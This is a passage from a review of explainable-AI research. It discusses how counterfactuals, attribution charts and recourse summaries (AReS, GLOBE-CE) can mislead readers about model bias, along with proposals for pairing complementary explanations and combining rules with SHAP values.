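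Xuan and colleagues report the 39% figure, but the other three figures in the last column are estimates from their regression coefficients. Random guessing would have been right 33% of the time, so people did worse than chance on three of the four unsettled statements.

One counterfactual showed a patient with a high predicted risk that the model would have predicted a low risk for a glucose level of 150 and a BMI of 29. A note explained that this was the smallest change to those two features that would reverse the prediction. A reader can correctly conclude that lowering the BMI alone would not have been enough, because that would have been a smaller change. But it would be an over-reading to conclude that glucose and BMI were the most influential features.

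Suppose the model gives 5 points for being over 50, 1 point for glucose above 150 and 1 point for a BMI above 29, and that 6 or more points mean high risk. A 60-year-old who is above both limits has 7 points. Lowering either value below its limit leaves 6 points, which is still high risk, but lowering both leaves 5, which is low risk. A counterfactual explanation can therefore truthfully say that the person would have been at low risk with lower glucose and BMI, without mentioning age, which contributes five of the seven points. In the same way, a woman who learns that she would have got a loan if she had worked longer hours might wrongly conclude that her sex played no part.

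A reader who reads too much into the importance chart could get the direction of a bias backwards. If the chart shows that sex matters a lot, the reader knows that the model uses it, but not whether it favours men or women. The local scores in SHAP and LIME do have a direction, but only for one applicant.

Xuan and colleagues conclude that explanations that are easy to understand are also more misleading. The pattern in the table fits this, but part of it may have a simpler cause. People who are confused by an explanation may choose "cannot infer", which is always right for the unsettled statement. Participants chose it fewer than two times in eight. Combined with the estimates above, this suggests they chose it for about 28% of the statements where it was right and 19% of those where it was wrong, so they were not good at telling the two apart. The statement about blood pressure is also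 debatable, because a reader who can see the whole model could work out an answer, depending on what "impact" means.

Participants who read too much into an explanation were often more confident than those who recognised its limits. The difference was significant for the importance chart and for the model itself, but not for the other two.

### The same remedies with and without their costs

People with a background in AI also fill in what a display leaves out. Ley, Mishra and Magazzeni (2023), in *GLOBE-CE*, asked such people to look for a bias in recourse, the changes that would turn a refusal into an approval. A model has a recourse bias against a group if people in that group have to change more to be approved.

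Ley and colleagues compared their method, GLOBE-CE, with AReS, an earlier method from Rawal and Lakkaraju's *Beyond Individualized Recourse* (2020). AReS summarises counterfactuals for a whole population as two-level rules. An outer condition picks out a group, such as women, and each rule inside it pairs a current situation with a change that would reverse the decision. AReS searches for a small set of rules that reverse the decision for as many people as possible through changes that are easy to make.

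AReS recommends a fixed change for everyone a rule covers, whereas GLOBE-CE finds one direction of change for a group and lets each person go only as far as necessary. For a refused applicant *x*, the altered applicant is

$$x_{\mathrm{CF}} = x + k\,\delta$$

where *δ* is the shared direction and *k* is the smallest step that works for that person. Suppose that three applicants need raises of 1,000, 2,000 and 9,000. A fixed rule has to recommend 9,000 to help all three. With variable steps, the average is 4,000.

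The researchers recruited 24 people and analysed 16, after removing seven who failed a question about the concepts and evening up the groups. Eight people saw summaries from AReS and eight saw summaries from GLOBE-CE. For the first model, both groups saw the same rules, but only the GLOBE-CE group saw the last two columns of this table:

| Group | Current situation | Change needed | Cost | Share of the group |
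|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | No job or property | Get both | 2 | 90% |
| Men | No healthcare | Get healthcare | 1 | 10% |
| Women | No job, property or savings | Get all three | 3 | 10% |
| Women | No healthcare | Get healthcare | 1 | 90% |

The recourse bias is against men. Their average cost is 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 1 = 1.9, while the average for women is 0.1 × 3 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.2, because most women need only healthcare. Without the costs and shares, the rules seem harder on women, who may need three changes where men need two.

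| Model and summary | Reported a bias | Described it correctly |
|---|---|---|
| First model, AReS | 7 of 8 | 0 of 8 |
| First model, GLOBE-CE | 7 of 8 | 7 of 8 |
| Second model, AReS | 1 of 8 | 0 of 8 |
| Second model, GLOBE-CE | 5 of 8 | 4 of 8 |

The two summaries would have looked equally good if the researchers had counted only how many people reported a bias in the first model. This model is confusing because its decisions were biased against women but its remedies were biased against men. Some AReS readers may have described the bias in the decisions, which was real but not what the researchers had asked about.

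The first comparison tested the effect of the missing numbers more than the difference between the two methods, since costs and shares could easily be added beside the AReS rules. In the second, a model discriminated against an invented group of foreign workers. AReS found remedies that cost more than necessary, which hid the difference between the groups, and seven of the eight people shown its results said the bias was hard to describe.

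Rawal and Lakkaraju report that people in their own user study detected biases in recourse very effectively with AReS, so such rules may work well when they contain the information needed to answer the question. However, all 16 people in the GLOBE-CE analysis had a background in AI, and lay readers might have struggled even with the costs shown.

*Optimal Recourse Summaries via Bi-Objective Decision Tree Learning* (Chatzis, Liartis and colleagues, 2026) uses a shallow decision tree to divide people into groups, each with one shared remedy. The method finds all the best trade-offs between how well the remedies work and how much effort they require, which an analyst could use to compare groups.

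### Choosing a second explanation to correct the first

In the first GLOBE-CE comparison, two extra columns corrected a misreading that the rules had invited. Xuan, Sokol and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging Complementary AI Explanations to Mitigate Misunderstanding in XAI*, propose doing this systematically. An analyst lists what an explanation leaves out, works out which gap readers are most likely to fill wrongly, and adds a second explanation that covers it. There are four criteria for choosing the second explanation:

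| Criterion | What the second explanation should do |
|---|---|
| Novelty | Add information that the first one lacks |
| Granularity | Offer a broader or more detailed view |
| Non-redundancy | Repeat little of the first one |
| Coherency | Share enough context for readers to connect the two |

Their main example pairs an attribution with a counterfactual. A model predicts a high risk of a heart attack, and cholesterol has the highest attribution score. A patient who saw only the scores might think that lowering cholesterol would be enough, which the counterfactual corrects by recommending a small reduction in blood pressure and more exercise instead. A patient who saw only the counterfactual might think that cholesterol hardly mattered, which the scores correct.

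Showing a counterfactual and an attribution together would also help the woman who applied for a loan. A counterfactual about working longer hours doesn't include her sex, but the attribution beside it would show −0.20 for it.

The researchers reject two other pairs. They consider decision rules and counterfactuals too similar, although LORE deliberately provides both. They also think readers would struggle to connect a counterfactual for one person with a chart of overall importance. However, Xuan and colleagues' 2024 paper had suggested adding feature importance to counterfactuals, and its chart also showed overall importance.

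To compare pairs, they define the information gain of a second explanation *Y* after a first explanation *X* as

$$IG(Y,X)=H(Y)-I(X;Y)$$

Here *H*(*Y*) is the amount of understandable information in *Y*, and *I*(*X*;*Y*) is the amount *X* and *Y* share. If *Y* contains 8 units and shares 3 with *X*, the gain is 5. The shared amount should be small but not zero, so the pair with the greatest gain isn't always the best. The formula is hard to apply because the researchers suggest only rough ways to measure *H*, such as counting features, and don't say how much overlap is right.

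Xuan and colleagues have not tested these pairs on anyone and leave user studies to future work. The loan experiment is a reason to run such studies before relying on the criteria, because people given extra profiles perceived less bias even though attribution scores and profiles seem to meet all four criteria. The profiles add what would happen if a feature changed, and both concern the same applicant.

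### Rules beside SHAP and LIME

Another proposal puts rules and attributions in the same chart. In *A Hybrid Human-Centric approach to combining Rule-based and Attribute based Explanations* (2025), Kathirgamanathan, Andrienko and Andrienko applied it to a model that classified the movements of fishing vessels, for example as trawling or anchoring. The model was a random forest, which combines the predictions of many decision trees. Its 100 trees yielded 9,939 rules, too many to read.

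The researchers removed contradictory and redundant rules, which left 9,515. Their chart divides each feature's values into ten ranges and uses darker shades for ranges that occur in more rules. Red bars beside each row show the feature's average SHAP value. In one case, distance from port appeared in many of the trees' rules for forward movement but had a low SHAP value, meaning it had little influence on the result. A reader who saw only the rules could easily have overestimated its influence.

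*Going Beyond Model-Centric XAI towards Human-Centric Explanations* (Kathirgamanathan, Andrienko and Andrienko, 2026) describes the later version, which compares up to three attribution methods side by side. A red cell means that a range of values counts towards a class, a blue cell means that it counts against the class, and a larger square inside a cell means more rules. The methods' results mostly agreed for the vessels' speed but not for how much their course curved. According to TreeSHAP, a version of SHAP for tree-based models, low curvature counted against forward movement. The rules, LIME and another version of SHAP all indicated the opposite.

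Kathirgamanathan and colleagues side with the majority, because a vessel moving forward should follow a fairly straight course. But that reasoning is about how vessels move, and the model may not have learned what an expert would expect. They also suggest leaving out or giving less weight to a method that repeatedly disagrees with both the other methods and expert knowledge. This advice is risky for someone looking for a bias, because a faithful explanation of a biased model will often contradict what experts expect. The 2025 version carried a similar risk, because the researchers removed several hundred more rules by hand, including some that conflicted with expert knowledge, and could have removed a rule that reflected a bias.

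They tested neither version on users and designed the later one for subject experts and developers. A lay reader would probably find it hard to use, because the chart has 1,080 cells with nine features, four types of movement, ten ranges of values and three attribution methods.
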